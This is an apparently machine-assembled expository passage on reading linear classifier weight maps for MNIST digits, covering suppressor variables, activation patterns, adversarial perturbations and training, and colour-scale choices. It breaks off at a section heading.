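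The factor of 2 comes from the noise, because within a class x₁ is on average 0.30/0.15 = 2 units lower when x₂ is one unit higher. Adding 2x₂ to x₁ cancels this shared noise and reduces the variance within each class from 1.02 to 0.42. The correlation with the label rises from 0.83 for x₁ alone to 0.92 for x₁ + 2x₂, and the error rate falls from 6.9% to 1.0%.

Standardising the weights changes their order. Over both classes together, x₁ has a standard deviation of 1.81 and x₂ has one of 0.39, so the standardised weights are about 12.9 and 5.5. The informative input, x₁, now has the larger weight, but x₂ still appears to matter, and a reader could not tell from the two weights that it is uninformative.

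A strong L2 penalty would shrink the weight on x₂ relative to the weight on x₁, but it would also reduce accuracy. Once the weight on x₂ was a tenth of the weight on x₁, the error rate would be 6.3%, almost as high as without x₂.

Haufe and colleagues repeated the exercise with 64 inputs in an 8 by 8 grid, which is closer to a weight map. A signal related to the class appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A stronger distractor, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners. They trained logistic regression on 100 simulated datasets and compared each weight map with the true signal. The average correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2.

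The penalties made the maps look more like the signal, but every version still had large weights in the upper-right corner, which contained only the distractor. Those weights were stable from one dataset to the next, so resampling would not have exposed them, although it does reveal arbitrary signs on twin pixels.

### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose drawing a different quantity, the activation pattern. It is the covariance of each input with the model's output, which equals the covariance matrix of the inputs times the weights. The covariance matrix here covers both classes together, so the variance of x₁ includes the gap between the class means and is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27. With weights of (1, 2), the covariances are

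for x₁: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

for x₂: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.

Dividing by the output's variance, also 2.67, gives (1, 0). The pattern shows the signal in x₁ and nothing in x₂.

Haufe and colleagues justify the method by writing each input as a fixed multiple of the model's output plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the output. They prove that the activation pattern is the only set of multiples that satisfies this condition. A classifier's weights combine the inputs into an output, and the pattern describes how strongly that output shows up in each input.

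The proof does not guarantee that the output is the true signal. If the classifier cancels the noise poorly, the noise also appears in the pattern. For example, a classifier that uses only x₁, with weights of (1, 0), has an activation pattern of (3.27, −0.30) / 3.27, or about (1, −0.09), and its output has a correlation of −0.43 with x₂. The pattern is nonzero for x₂ even though x₂ has no weight and no information about the class. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise considering a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. The method also describes only linear relationships between the inputs and the output.

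An activation pattern cannot replace the weights as a description of the model, because it doesn't show how a stray mark would change the logit. Two identical pixels have the same pattern value whether their weights are 0.5 and 0.5 or 3 and −2. This makes the pattern more stable than the weights, but you can't tell from it how the logit would change if only one of the pixels changed.

On digits, the pattern would look much like the class-mean difference, and the training equations show why. At the minimum of the unpenalised loss for 3 against 7, the average of (y − p) and the average of (y − p)x are both zero. It follows that

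covariance of x with p = covariance of x with y.

If half the images are 3s, the right-hand side is a quarter of the average 3 minus the average 7. When output is measured as a probability, the fully trained classifier's activation pattern is therefore proportional to its weight map after the first step from zero. No finite weights minimise the loss for 3 and 7, but the two sides approach each other as p approaches y. When output is measured as a logit, the match is only approximate for logistic regression, but Haufe and colleagues prove that it is exact for classifiers fitted by unpenalised least squares.

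The pattern is a blurred 3 over a blurred 7, however noisy the weight map is. It shows which pixels carry information, but averaging images would give the same picture without training a classifier. Similarly, in the simulation on the 8 by 8 grid, activation patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true signal, but the covariance of each input with the label, which also requires no classifier, did about as well.

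### Which explanations give credit to a suppressor

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derive what a range of explanation methods produce for two inputs like these. Most assign some importance to the suppressor. The differences between methods are easy to see in Haufe and colleagues' example, where the score is x₁ + 2x₂, when x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.5.

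| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 2 |
| Contribution measured from the average | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value that uses the correlation | 1.99 | 0.51 |
| Smallest change that brings the score to zero | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Error rate after shuffling the input (1.0% before) | 50% | 12% |
| Average score of all cases with the same value of this input | 1.48 | 0 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

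Wilming and colleagues reach the same conclusion about integrated gradients and about LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model around it. The methods that assign no importance to x₂ all account for how the inputs vary together. One of them is PatternAttribution, which multiplies each weight by its activation pattern.

Using the correlations is not enough by itself. The version of the Shapley value in the third row, which Chen and colleagues call observational, uses them to predict the unknown inputs from the known ones. But if two identical pixels have weights of 1 and 0, each receives half the credit, because knowing either one reveals the other.

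The credit for the suppressor, x₂, is an average over the two orders in which the inputs can become known. If x₂ is known first, the expected score stays at zero, because the expected value of x₁ falls by 2x₂ and cancels the direct effect of x₂. If x₁ is known first, x₂ gets credit for the difference between its actual value and the value predicted from x₁. The average is 0.51, about half the credit x₂ gets when the method ignores the correlation.

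Observational Shapley values can also give credit to an input that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit because it correlates with the inputs the model did use. They suggest that this could help reveal a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute.

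Their main evidence for the observational version comes from gene activity in leukaemia patients. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, summed their activity and added noise to create an artificial drug response, then fitted a linear model with an L1 penalty. Ranking the genes by observational Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by w(x − mean), probably because the L1 penalty had left only single genes from correlated groups in the model.

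Adding an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across such groups, worked about as well and took seconds instead of six hours. The experiment is good evidence that sharing credit helps when inputs duplicate each other. The two-input example shows that the observational version does not filter out suppressors, which this experiment did not test.

Martin and Haufe try to fix this with knowledge of cause and effect. Their version of the Shapley value treats the other inputs as if an experimenter had set them, which removes the link between breakfast and diabetes that appears once the glucose reading is known. Carbohydrate is then given no credit. But the analyst has to know which variables cause which. That is feasible for a blood test and hard to imagine for 784 pixels.

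They also explain that testing each input separately is not a complete solution, because two inputs can jointly determine a label even when neither carries any information alone. Their example is a label equal to the product of two random inputs. This works if the inputs are +1 or −1, but they use 0 and 1, which makes each input correlated with the product. A network can use inputs that are informative only in combination, but a linear classifier cannot.

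### Extending patterns to non-linear models

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapt activation patterns to models whose weights differ from one image to the next. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear approximation to the model around the image being explained. It then computes the covariance between each input and the approximation's output, giving more influence to training images that resemble that image.

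They illustrate it with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The label is the sign of s₁ × s₂, and d is noise. The best model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), so x₃ is a suppressor. Near any given point, the model behaves like a linear one with weights

(x₂ + x₃, x₁ − x₃, x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃).

The third weight is usually not zero, even though x₃ has zero covariance with the output. The covariance is zero because x₃ covaries with the three inputs in proportion to 1, −1 and 1, and the first weight minus the second plus the third is always zero.

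This derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very narrow neighbourhood, smoothly distributed data vary about equally in every direction, so the covariance step would return the original weights almost unchanged, including the weight on the suppressor. The neighbourhood therefore has to be wide enough for its data to show the correlation that the method is meant to correct for.

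On synthetic images with known answers, PatternLocal was clearly better than other explanation methods at two non-linear tasks, except when the shapes were shifted and rotated on smoothed noise. In that setting, simple edge-detection filters, which ignore the model, did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method's settings against the known answers, which a user with real images could not do. PatternLocal needs images whose parts line up, as they do more closely in MNIST's centred digits than in ordinary photographs.

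The success of edge filters suggests that some explanations may mostly reflect the image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, on half of each, or on none. Networks trained under the first condition relied on the watermark. Their score, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

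Yet five popular explanation methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups. The watermark's visibility in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in its relative importance, while its informativeness in training explained at most 3%. The highlighting is therefore poor evidence that a network learned to use the watermark as a clue. It may still correctly indicate that the network is sensitive to the watermark, since even a network that has never seen one may be.

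### How often suppressors dominate a map

Examples built to contain a suppressor do not show how common the problem is. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, looked for it in more realistic data. They split recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient into two made-up conditions and added an artificial signal to some electrodes in one condition. They then trained two kinds of linear classifier and ranked the electrodes by the size of their weights.

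Electrodes without the added signal sometimes ranked above electrodes with it, but only when the signal was weak. Electrodes without the signal rarely reached the top ten, especially when the signal was strong or present at many electrodes. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives, but when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes help locate a signal, but that it is hard to know whether they do so in a given dataset.

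Their result is compatible with the two-input example, although signal strength affects the two differently. In the formula for the optimal weights, moving the class means further apart increases both weights but keeps their ratio at 1 to 2, so a stronger signal would not remove the false positive. In support vector machines, one of the two kinds of model they used, the boundary depends mainly on the gap between the classes when they are far apart, and cancelling noise gains little. With only 116 trials, this probably accounts for much of the improvement.

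Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda studied one patient and did not vary the correlation between electrodes that creates suppressors. Their results give good reason to doubt that suppressors dominate every weight map, but do not show how often suppressors matter in digit images, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should show a suppressor. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, argue that an input should count as important only if it is statistically related to the label. Influencing the model's output is not enough, they argue, because people assume that a highlighted input has something to do with the label. In their example, a disease is equally common in both sexes, but the normal level of a blood marker differs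 between them. A good classifier uses sex to correct the marker, and a doctor who sees sex highlighted may conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

The opposing argument is that the classifier does use sex, so an explanation that leaves it out misdescribes the classifier. Chen and colleagues take this view for most uses of explanations. They recommend w(x − mean) when the goal is to explain a particular model, such as one that rejected a loan application, and the observational version when the goal is to learn about the world.

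Both sides agree on the score's sensitivity to x₂. If x₂ rises by one unit and x₁ stays the same, the score x₁ + 2x₂ rises by 2. They also agree that x₂ alone gives no information about the class. They disagree partly about which of these facts the word "important" should refer to, and more precise wording would settle that part.

Contribution is harder because it depends on what happens to the other inputs when one changes. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example in which x₁ = y − x₂ and the model computes x₁ + x₂. The output always equals the label y and is unrelated to x₂, although x₂ has a weight of 1. They argue that such cases cast doubt on the idea of a model "using" an input. They also say that intervening on x₂ would not change the output. This is true if x₁ adjusts as it does in the data, but if someone alters only the recorded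 value of x₂, the output changes by the same amount.

Both kinds of change happen in practice. If the sensor for x₂ in the two-input example got stuck at 1, the classifier's error rate would rise from 1.0% to about 35%, and an engineer who had seen only the activation pattern would have had no warning. Conversely, a surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut might remove the wrong tissue if they read large weights as signs of brain function. Haufe and colleagues gave this example in their earlier paper.

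The disagreement is over whether sensitivity is enough to judge a model. The 2026 paper argues that it is not, even for finding faults in the model itself. Suppose a hiring model has a weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The weight alone does not show whether it exploits a difference between men and women in the training data or removes an irrelevant difference from another input, such as a test on which one group scores lower for reasons unrelated to the job.

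This is a strong argument against treating every weight on a protected attribute as evidence of bias, but the weight still matters. It shows whether a model breaks a rule against treating two applicants differently when their records differ only in sex. The activation pattern is the right thing to check if the rule instead forbids a difference in average scores between men and women. A model that removes an irrelevant sex difference from a test score can satisfy the second rule only by breaking the first.

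## Many small weights: what perturbed digits reveal

A weight map makes it easy to see how sensitive the classifier is to one pixel, but not how sensitive it is to many pixels changing together. Viewers look at the strongest cells, but the faint ones can matter more in total.

Suppose a map for 3 against 7 has 20 strong cells with weights of 1 or −1 and 764 faint cells with weights of 0.05 or −0.05. The absolute values of the faint weights add up to 38.2, and those of the strong weights to 20. But on a colour scale from −1 to 1 the faint cells look almost white, so a viewer would describe only the strong cells.

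Now let someone change every pixel by at most ε. To raise the logit as much as possible, they add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Each pixel then contributes ε|w|, so

largest change in the logit = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₇₈₄|).

With ε = 0.1, perturbing the image can change the example map's logit by up to 5.8, of which 3.8 comes from the faint cells. A decrease of 5.8 would take an image's logit from 4 to −1.8, and the classifier's probability that the image is a 3 from 0.98 to 0.14.

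For a linear model, this is the worst case because every pixel shifts the logit as much as it can. We can therefore use the weights to predict that the change can flip only images whose logit is closer to zero than ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, a blank pixel cannot lose ink, so the largest possible shift in the logit is smaller, but we can still calculate it from the weights and the image.

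Ordinary noise hardly reveals this weakness. If each pixel of the example moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects cancel and the logit typically changes by only about 0.5.

Faint weights can be useful, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) show with an artificial dataset in *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness*. One input matches the label 70% of the time. The others are noisy, with means that differ only slightly between the classes. With 900 noisy inputs, each with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, a single input is right 54% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time. Shifting each noisy input by 0.2 toward the other class's mean swaps the two means, and the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on such data falls to 2.3%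 or less under this change, however much training data it had.

### From 1.6% errors to 99%

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) applied the worst-case change to real digits. Their logistic regression for 3 against 7 misclassified 1.6% of the images. After they changed every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of its weight, it misclassified 99%. Nearly every digit's logit must therefore have been smaller in magnitude than a quarter of the sum of the absolute weights.

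A ten-digit softmax classifier did no better, with an error rate of 99.9% and an average probability of 79.3% for its wrong answers. With ten classes, a single map is arbitrary, and so is the sum of its absolute weights. The useful sum comes from the difference between two maps. For example, the score for 3 minus the score for 7 can change by at most ε times the sum of |w₃ − w₇|.

Goodfellow and colleagues used these results to argue that linear behaviour is enough to make a classifier fragile. An image with 256 grey levels cannot record differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should ignore them. But if there are n inputs and the average absolute weight is m, changing each input by ε can move the logit by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε is tiny.

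The digit experiment is a weak example of tiny changes adding up, because it changes pixels by 0.25, about 64 times 1/255. For a similar classifier of 5s and 7s, Tsipras and colleagues report a sum of absolute weights of 41.08. Changes of 1/255 per pixel could move that classifier's logit by at most 0.16, which multiplies the odds by 1.17. Goodfellow and colleagues defend using 0.25 on the grounds that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty.

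Tanay and Griffin object to the argument from the number of inputs, because the logit also grows as inputs are added. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, added a little noise to both versions and trained a linear support vector machine on each. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making either classifier misread 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the larger images had 51 times as many pixels.

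This refutes the idea that more pixels always make a classifier more fragile. But the added pixels in the enlarged images are mostly interpolated from the old ones, so they add no information about the digit. In the artificial dataset, each new input adds information about the class, so a classifier can reach the same accuracy from weaker inputs. With 90,000 inputs, means of 0.01 and −0.01 are enough for 99.9% accuracy, and shifting each input by 0.02 is enough to make the classifier fail.

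### The dispute over the pattern

Goodfellow and colleagues printed the signs of the weights as a black-and-white picture, because the worst-case change adds or subtracts this pattern. They judged it "not readily recognizable to a human observer" as having anything to do with 3s and 7s, even though the classifier was simple and fitted the data well. If they are right, a linear classifier can be accurate for reasons that people can't see in its map.

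Tanay and Griffin disagree. They compared the weights from Goodfellow and colleagues' paper with those of their own support vector machines and with the average 3 minus the average 7, and argue that all of them look alike. On this view, the perturbation is easy to interpret because it adds some of the average 7 to a 3 and removes some of the average 3. They also note that anyone can see these changes, whereas the changes that fool deep networks on photographs can be imperceptible.

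Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argue that taking the signs of the weights hides the resemblance. Weights around the edge of the frame are close to zero but rarely exactly zero, so taking their signs produces a noisy border, three to five pixels wide, with the same contrast as the strokes. In the example map at the start of this section, the faint cells would fill 97% of a sign picture.

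They then tested whether a more digit-like map makes a classifier more robust. They started the weights at the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7 and trained for 10,000 steps with an L2 penalty. At ε = 0.25, the classifier misread 59% of the perturbed digits instead of 99%, while its error on clean digits rose from 1.6% to about 4%. Most of the improvement came from the starting weights, which before training already gave an error of about 60% on perturbed digits and 5.2% on clean ones.

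The step size was so small that each weight could move by only about 0.1 in total, so this experiment doesn't show that training would find such a map by itself. Galloway and colleagues addressed this by training classifiers from random weights under strong penalties. These also misclassified about 4% of clean digits, and they misclassified 64% of perturbed digits with an L2 penalty and 43% with L1. L1 has an advantage in this test because it penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which determines how far the worst-case change can shift the classifier's score.

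Goodfellow and colleagues showed that their classifier is fragile, and nobody in the dispute denies it. Their remark about recognisability and the reply that the weights look like a 3 minus a 7 are both impressions of one picture, although Tanay and Griffin's measurements on their own classifiers give the reply some support. In their penalty sweep, the weights of the classifier with the lowest test error were roughly 45 degrees from the class-mean difference, so that difference accounts for about half the sum of squared weights. The resemblance is therefore real but partial, and the other half may be what Goodfellow and colleagues could not read. None of the three papers includes a test of what independent viewers see in the weights.

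Galloway and colleagues have shown that a classifier with a digit-like map can be less fragile, but a 59% error rate is still high. They argue that the digits altered to fool their classifier are ambiguous even to people, with an average 3 clearly visible over a 7. If so, some of the remaining errors are on images that no longer have one correct answer. That would also weaken the claim that people read perturbed digits easily, at least for digits altered to fool this classifier.

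### Training on perturbed digits

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for such changes by altering each training image in the worst possible way before every step. For logistic regression this has a simple formula. Let m be the image's margin, the logit counted in favour of the correct digit, so that m = z for a 3 and m = −z for a 7. The usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The worst-case change lowers the margin by ε times the sum of absolute weights, so the loss becomes

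log(1 + e^(−m + ε × sum of |w|)).

If ε is 0.2 and the absolute weights sum to 40, an image with a margin of 6 counts as if its margin were −2, and its loss rises from 0.002 to 2.1. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this result but misplaced the label in their formula, which makes large weights reduce the loss for one of the two digits. Galloway and colleagues pointed out the error. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies how gradient descent behaves on the corrected loss.

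An L1 penalty also adds the sum of absolute weights to the loss, but here the sum is inside the logarithm. Once an image has a large enough margin, its loss is nearly flat and it stops shrinking the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as an advantage over L1, which never stops shrinking them. When Galloway and colleagues trained on 3s and 7s with ε = 0.25, however, too many perturbed digits stayed near or beyond the boundary, so the weights kept shrinking until only a few pixels had any weight.

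A threshold decides which pixels survive. For one image, gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to

q × (±x − ε × sign of w),

with a plus for a 3 and a minus for a 7, where q is the probability that the model gives to the wrong digit after the change. The first term comes from the ink and the second pulls the weight towards zero. A weight can stay away from zero only if the average of ±x, with each image counted in proportion to q, exceeds ε in size. When all images count equally and the classes have the same size, that average is half the class-mean difference. At ε = 0.2, a pixel then needs average ink that differs by at least 0.4 between the two digits. As training proceeds the hard images count for more, so the rule becomes approximate.

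Tsipras and colleagues looked for this threshold in linear classifiers of 5s and 7s. Standard training put weight on pixels that were barely correlated with the digit, including some in the background. They suggest that this is partly chance, because an uninformative pixel will almost always have slightly more ink in one class of a finite training set. Training on perturbed digits with ε = 0.2 left weight on only a few strongly correlated pixels.

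They report that the sum of absolute weights fell from 41.08 to 13.69, so changes of 0.2 per pixel could move the logit by 2.7 instead of 8.2. The drop alone proves little, because dividing every weight and the intercept by three would have the same effect without changing any classification. The same table also gives 13.69% as the standard classifier's accuracy on perturbed training digits, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. The sum is more doubtful, since the percentage is close to the 14.95% reported for test digits. The table also shows the second classifier with higher test accuracy on perturbed digits (74.65%) than on clean ones (70.05%), which is impossible if the perturbation is really the worst case.

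The map itself and a further experiment are better evidence. Tsipras and colleagues ranked the pixels by their correlation with the label and trained ordinary classifiers on only the top ones. With few pixels, the classifiers resisted perturbation even better than the adversarially trained one. As they added weaker pixels, accuracy on clean digits rose and resistance fell. The weakly correlated pixels as a group therefore carry real information about the digits, even if chance explains some of their weights.

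### What a cleaner map buys and costs

Galloway and colleagues give the clearest account of this trade-off for classifying 3s against 7s. Training on digits perturbed at ε = 0.25 lowered the error on perturbed digits from 99% to about 29% but raised the error on clean digits from 1.6% to about 4%. This result also qualifies Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion that linear models lack the capacity to resist such perturbations.

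The gain applies only to small changes spread over many pixels. Galloway and colleagues found the few pixels with the largest positive and negative weights and set them to full ink. Changing about 20 such pixels reduced the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy to chance or below. The ordinary classifier, whose weight was spread more widely, withstood this attack, and the one with the L2 penalty held up reasonably well against both kinds of change. A sensor with a few faulty pixels could cause similar errors.

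The example map shows why different maps do better under the two kinds of change. The table gives the most each group of cells can move the logit.

| Change allowed | 20 strong cells | 764 faint cells |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by up to 0.1 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Any changes whose squares add up to 1 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Any 20 pixels by a full unit | 20 | 1.0 |

The strong cells in a pixel map show fairly well how a few faulty pixels could affect the classifier, but a viewer who looks only at them will underestimate the effect of a slight change across the whole image. Removing the faint cells makes the map a better guide to that effect, but also makes the classifier depend more heavily on the remaining pixels.

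Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, find a similar exchange in networks with hidden layers, where the gradient map of one image takes the place of the weight map. They prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, a close relative of adversarial training favours gradients with a small average sum of absolute values. In a linear model, this penalty reduces to the sum of absolute weights plus a multiple of the root of the sum of squares. In their tests on photographs with much deeper networks, a small ε already gave sparser gradient maps at nearly the same accuracy. Training against changes limited by their sum of squares did not, which fits the table because that limit gives an attacker less reason to use the faint cells.

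Larger values of ε have greater drawbacks. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained a small network on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST with ε = 0.1. Accuracy on perturbed pictures rose from 9.5% to 67.7%, but accuracy on clean ones fell from 89.9% to 79.9%. The gradient maps became sparser, but they also changed more between similar images with nearly the same logits. A linear classifier's maps don't change this way, because the gradient of its logit is the same for every image.

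A legible model can also expose its training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines attacks that reconstruct faces from a trained face classifier. The more robust classifiers generally had gradients with more recognisable structure, and the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers traced the eyes, nose and mouth. In a linear classifier, a heavily penalised map is close to one class's average image minus another's, so if each class held photographs of one person, the map would show both people's faces.

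A recognisable gradient is still weak evidence that a network represents images as people do. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions in which natural photographs vary with the main directions in networks' own spaces of images. The two sets of directions matched no better than chance for ordinary networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones.

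People prefer the cleaner maps. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience whether a map gave enough information to understand the network's decision. On a five-point scale, maps from ordinary networks averaged 2.08 and maps from adversarially trained ones averaged 2.99. These ratings are impressions, and the study did not test whether the students could predict what a network would do. Many students described the maps from adversarially trained networks as "sharper but incomplete" because they left out parts of the object. In a linear digit classifier, such gaps would be accurate, because the missing strokes are ones the classifier has stopped using.

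## Drawing the map and what people take from it

The same weights can produce different-looking maps, depending on how the software turns numbers into colours. Someone has to choose which values get the strongest colours, and that choice can change what a viewer concludes about the classifier.

### Two drawings of the same weights

Suppose a classifier separates 0s from 1s in images of 3 by 3 pixels, with 0 as the positive class. The table gives the weights row by row, then each cell's colour strength on two scales. Positive percentages are shades of blue and negative ones are shades of red.

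| Weights | Colour on a scale from −3 to 3 | Colour on a scale from −0.4 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 7%, 10%, 7% | 50%, 75%, 50% |
| 0.3, −0.4, 0.3 | 10%, −13%, 10% | 75%, −100%, 75% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 3.0 | 7%, 10%, 100% | 50%, 75%, 100% |

On the wide scale, the map is nearly white except for one solid blue corner, so the classifier seems to depend on a single pixel. On the narrow scale, the map shows a blue ring around a red centre, so the classifier seems to respond to the shape of a 0.

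Both drawings are accurate if they have a colour bar. Full ink in the corner multiplies the odds of a 0 by 20, while full ink in the other seven cells of the ring multiplies them by only 6 in total. But if real digits almost never reach that corner, the narrow scale gives a better idea of how the classifier sorts them. A map of standardised weights would also show the ring, because the corner would fade. The wide scale is better for finding a pixel where a stray mark could cause a misclassification.

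The narrow scale clips the weights, giving every weight beyond the limit the same colour as the limit. The corner's weight is 7.5 times the limit, but its cell looks the same as one with a weight of 0.4. scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST* also clips, drawing the pixel weights of 16 units in a small network on a grey scale from half the lowest weight to half the highest. According to the page, very large weights may indicate weak regularisation or a high learning rate. But on this scale the largest weight looks the same as one half its size, and the code draws no colour bar.

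A grey scale can also hide where zero is. Mid-grey stands for zero only if the two limits are equally far from zero. With scikit-learn's rule, the nine weights above would get limits of −0.2 and 1.5, so mid-grey would mean 0.65 and a weight of zero would be almost black. The ring's positive weights would be dark grey, and a viewer could easily mistake them for negative ones. A two-colour scale with white at zero prevents this confusion.

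### Other choices that change the picture

The ten maps can share one colour scale or each have their own. Separate scales give every map strong contrast, but the same colour can stand for different weights. If the largest weight is 0.5 in the map for the digit 1 and 2 in the map for the digit 8, both appear as the same deep blue. A shared scale allows comparisons between classes, but a single extreme weight can make all ten maps look pale.

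Drawing only the signs of the weights removes differences in size. In the nine-pixel map, the corner would look the same as a cell with a weight of 0.2, or even 0.001. This can turn a faint border into conspicuous noise, as it did in the maps for 3 against 7.

Some maps mark cells near zero in a special colour. Baek and colleagues used yellow for values below 0.01, presumably ignoring the sign, when they compared their harmonic loss with cross-entropy. The yellow makes the harmonic maps' clean borders easy to see, but the threshold means different things for the two models. A harmonic weight is a coordinate of a point in the same space as the images, so 0.01 is 1% of full ink, whereas a cross-entropy weight is the change in a logit per unit of ink. If the pixels ran from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, equivalent harmonic weights would be 255 times larger and equivalent cross-entropy weights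 255 times smaller. The harmonic maps would then lose much of their yellow and the cross-entropy maps would gain more, although neither classifier's decisions would have changed.

Plotting software can also blend the colours of neighbouring cells. Halfway between weights of 3 and −2, linear blending shows the colour for 0.5, although the classifier has no pixel there. Blurring the weights before drawing them is worse, because opposite weights on neighbouring pixels can cancel and vanish from the map. Both make strokes look more continuous than the weights are, so a map meant as evidence should show plain square cells.

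### Research on colour scales

Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020), in *The misuse of colour in science communication*, recommend two-colour scales for data centred on zero. They compare leaving out the colour bar to leaving the labels off a graph's axes. They also advise against scales that pair red and green of similar lightness, since about 8% of men and 0.5% of women have a colour-vision deficiency. Red and blue are a safer pair, but strong red and strong blue both turn dark grey in a black-and-white print, so the hole in the map for 0 would merge with the ring around it.

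Experiments give some support for using two-colour scales in detailed maps. In *Graphical Perception of Continuous Quantitative Maps*, Reda, Nalawade and Ansah-Koi (2018) tested nine colour scales on pictures of artificial terrain in three online experiments. Two-colour scales did best when the terrain had a lot of fine detail, although the researchers had expected scales that brighten steadily to work best for recognising forms. *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports a consistent result from a computed measure of colour differences. Two-colour scales and scales with many hues show differences in steepness better at high levels of detail, while all the scales do about equally well at low levels.

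A weight map from a lightly penalised classifier is mostly fine detail, so these results probably apply to it. But the participants judged smoothly varying terrain, whereas a weight map has 784 squares whose values can change abruptly from one to the next.

The evidence on rainbow scales is mixed. Crameri and colleagues want scientists to abandon them because the scales' uneven steps create false boundaries and can distort values by more than 7% of the displayed range. Yet in the terrain experiments, people read values at a point most accurately with a rainbow scale. In another paper, Reda suggests that findings on rainbow scales differ because participants were given different tasks. Someone looking at a weight map usually wants to see patterns and the signs of the weights, and a rainbow has no colour that obviously means zero.

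Grey scales have other weaknesses. *The Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth* (2026) simulates a reader who matches each colour to the legend, and finds that a grey scale conveys values poorly because similar shades are hard to tell apart. A grey cell also looks lighter next to a dark one. Even in coloured maps, touching cells can alter each other's perceived colour, according to Crameri and colleagues. Gaps between the cells would reduce the problem but break up the strokes that viewers hope to see.

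People also tend to assume that darker means more. In *The relation between color and spatial structure for interpreting colormap data visualizations*, Sibrel, Rathore and colleagues (2020) showed students maps of imaginary animal sightings and asked which side had more. The 60 students analysed in the first experiment answered faster when the legend assigned dark colours to large quantities, even when the map had an obvious hotspot. In scikit-learn's grey maps the largest weights are white, so a reader without a legend may mistake the black cells, which hold the most negative weights, for the largest. On a two-colour scale with a white centre, darker cells are further from zero, which fits this assumption if the reader is judging size and ignoring sign.

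### Strokes in the picture and strokes in the model

A table of 784 weights contains the same numbers as a map but doesn't show which pixels are neighbours. Few readers of a table would notice, for example, that pixel 315 lies directly above pixel 343. On a map, a viewer can see at once that a dozen positive weights form an arc. Weights in unexpected places also stand out, such as the few border pixels that dominated Tanay and Griffin's map after they normalised the inputs. A logo printed in the corner of every image of one class would probably show up too. The coefficients of a credit model lack this advantage because they have no natural arrangement.

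However, the classifier does not use the arrangement. A visible arc shows where the positive weights are, not that the classifier recognises arcs.

Suppose the arc consists of ten cells with a weight of 0.2 each. A connected line through five of them raises the logit by 1, and so do five separate dots on alternate cells, because each pixel adds the same amount whatever its neighbours contain. To score the connected line higher, a model would need a term that depends on several pixels jointly.

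The idea that the classifier matches templates is closer to the truth, since it compares every image with one fixed pattern of weights per class. But an image doesn't have to resemble the digit to get a high score. In the nine-pixel example, the highest-scoring image has full ink in all eight outer cells. This ink adds 4.8 to the logit, and 3.0 of that comes from one corner. A solid mark in that corner alone would add more than a well-drawn ring that misses it.

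### Digits that move

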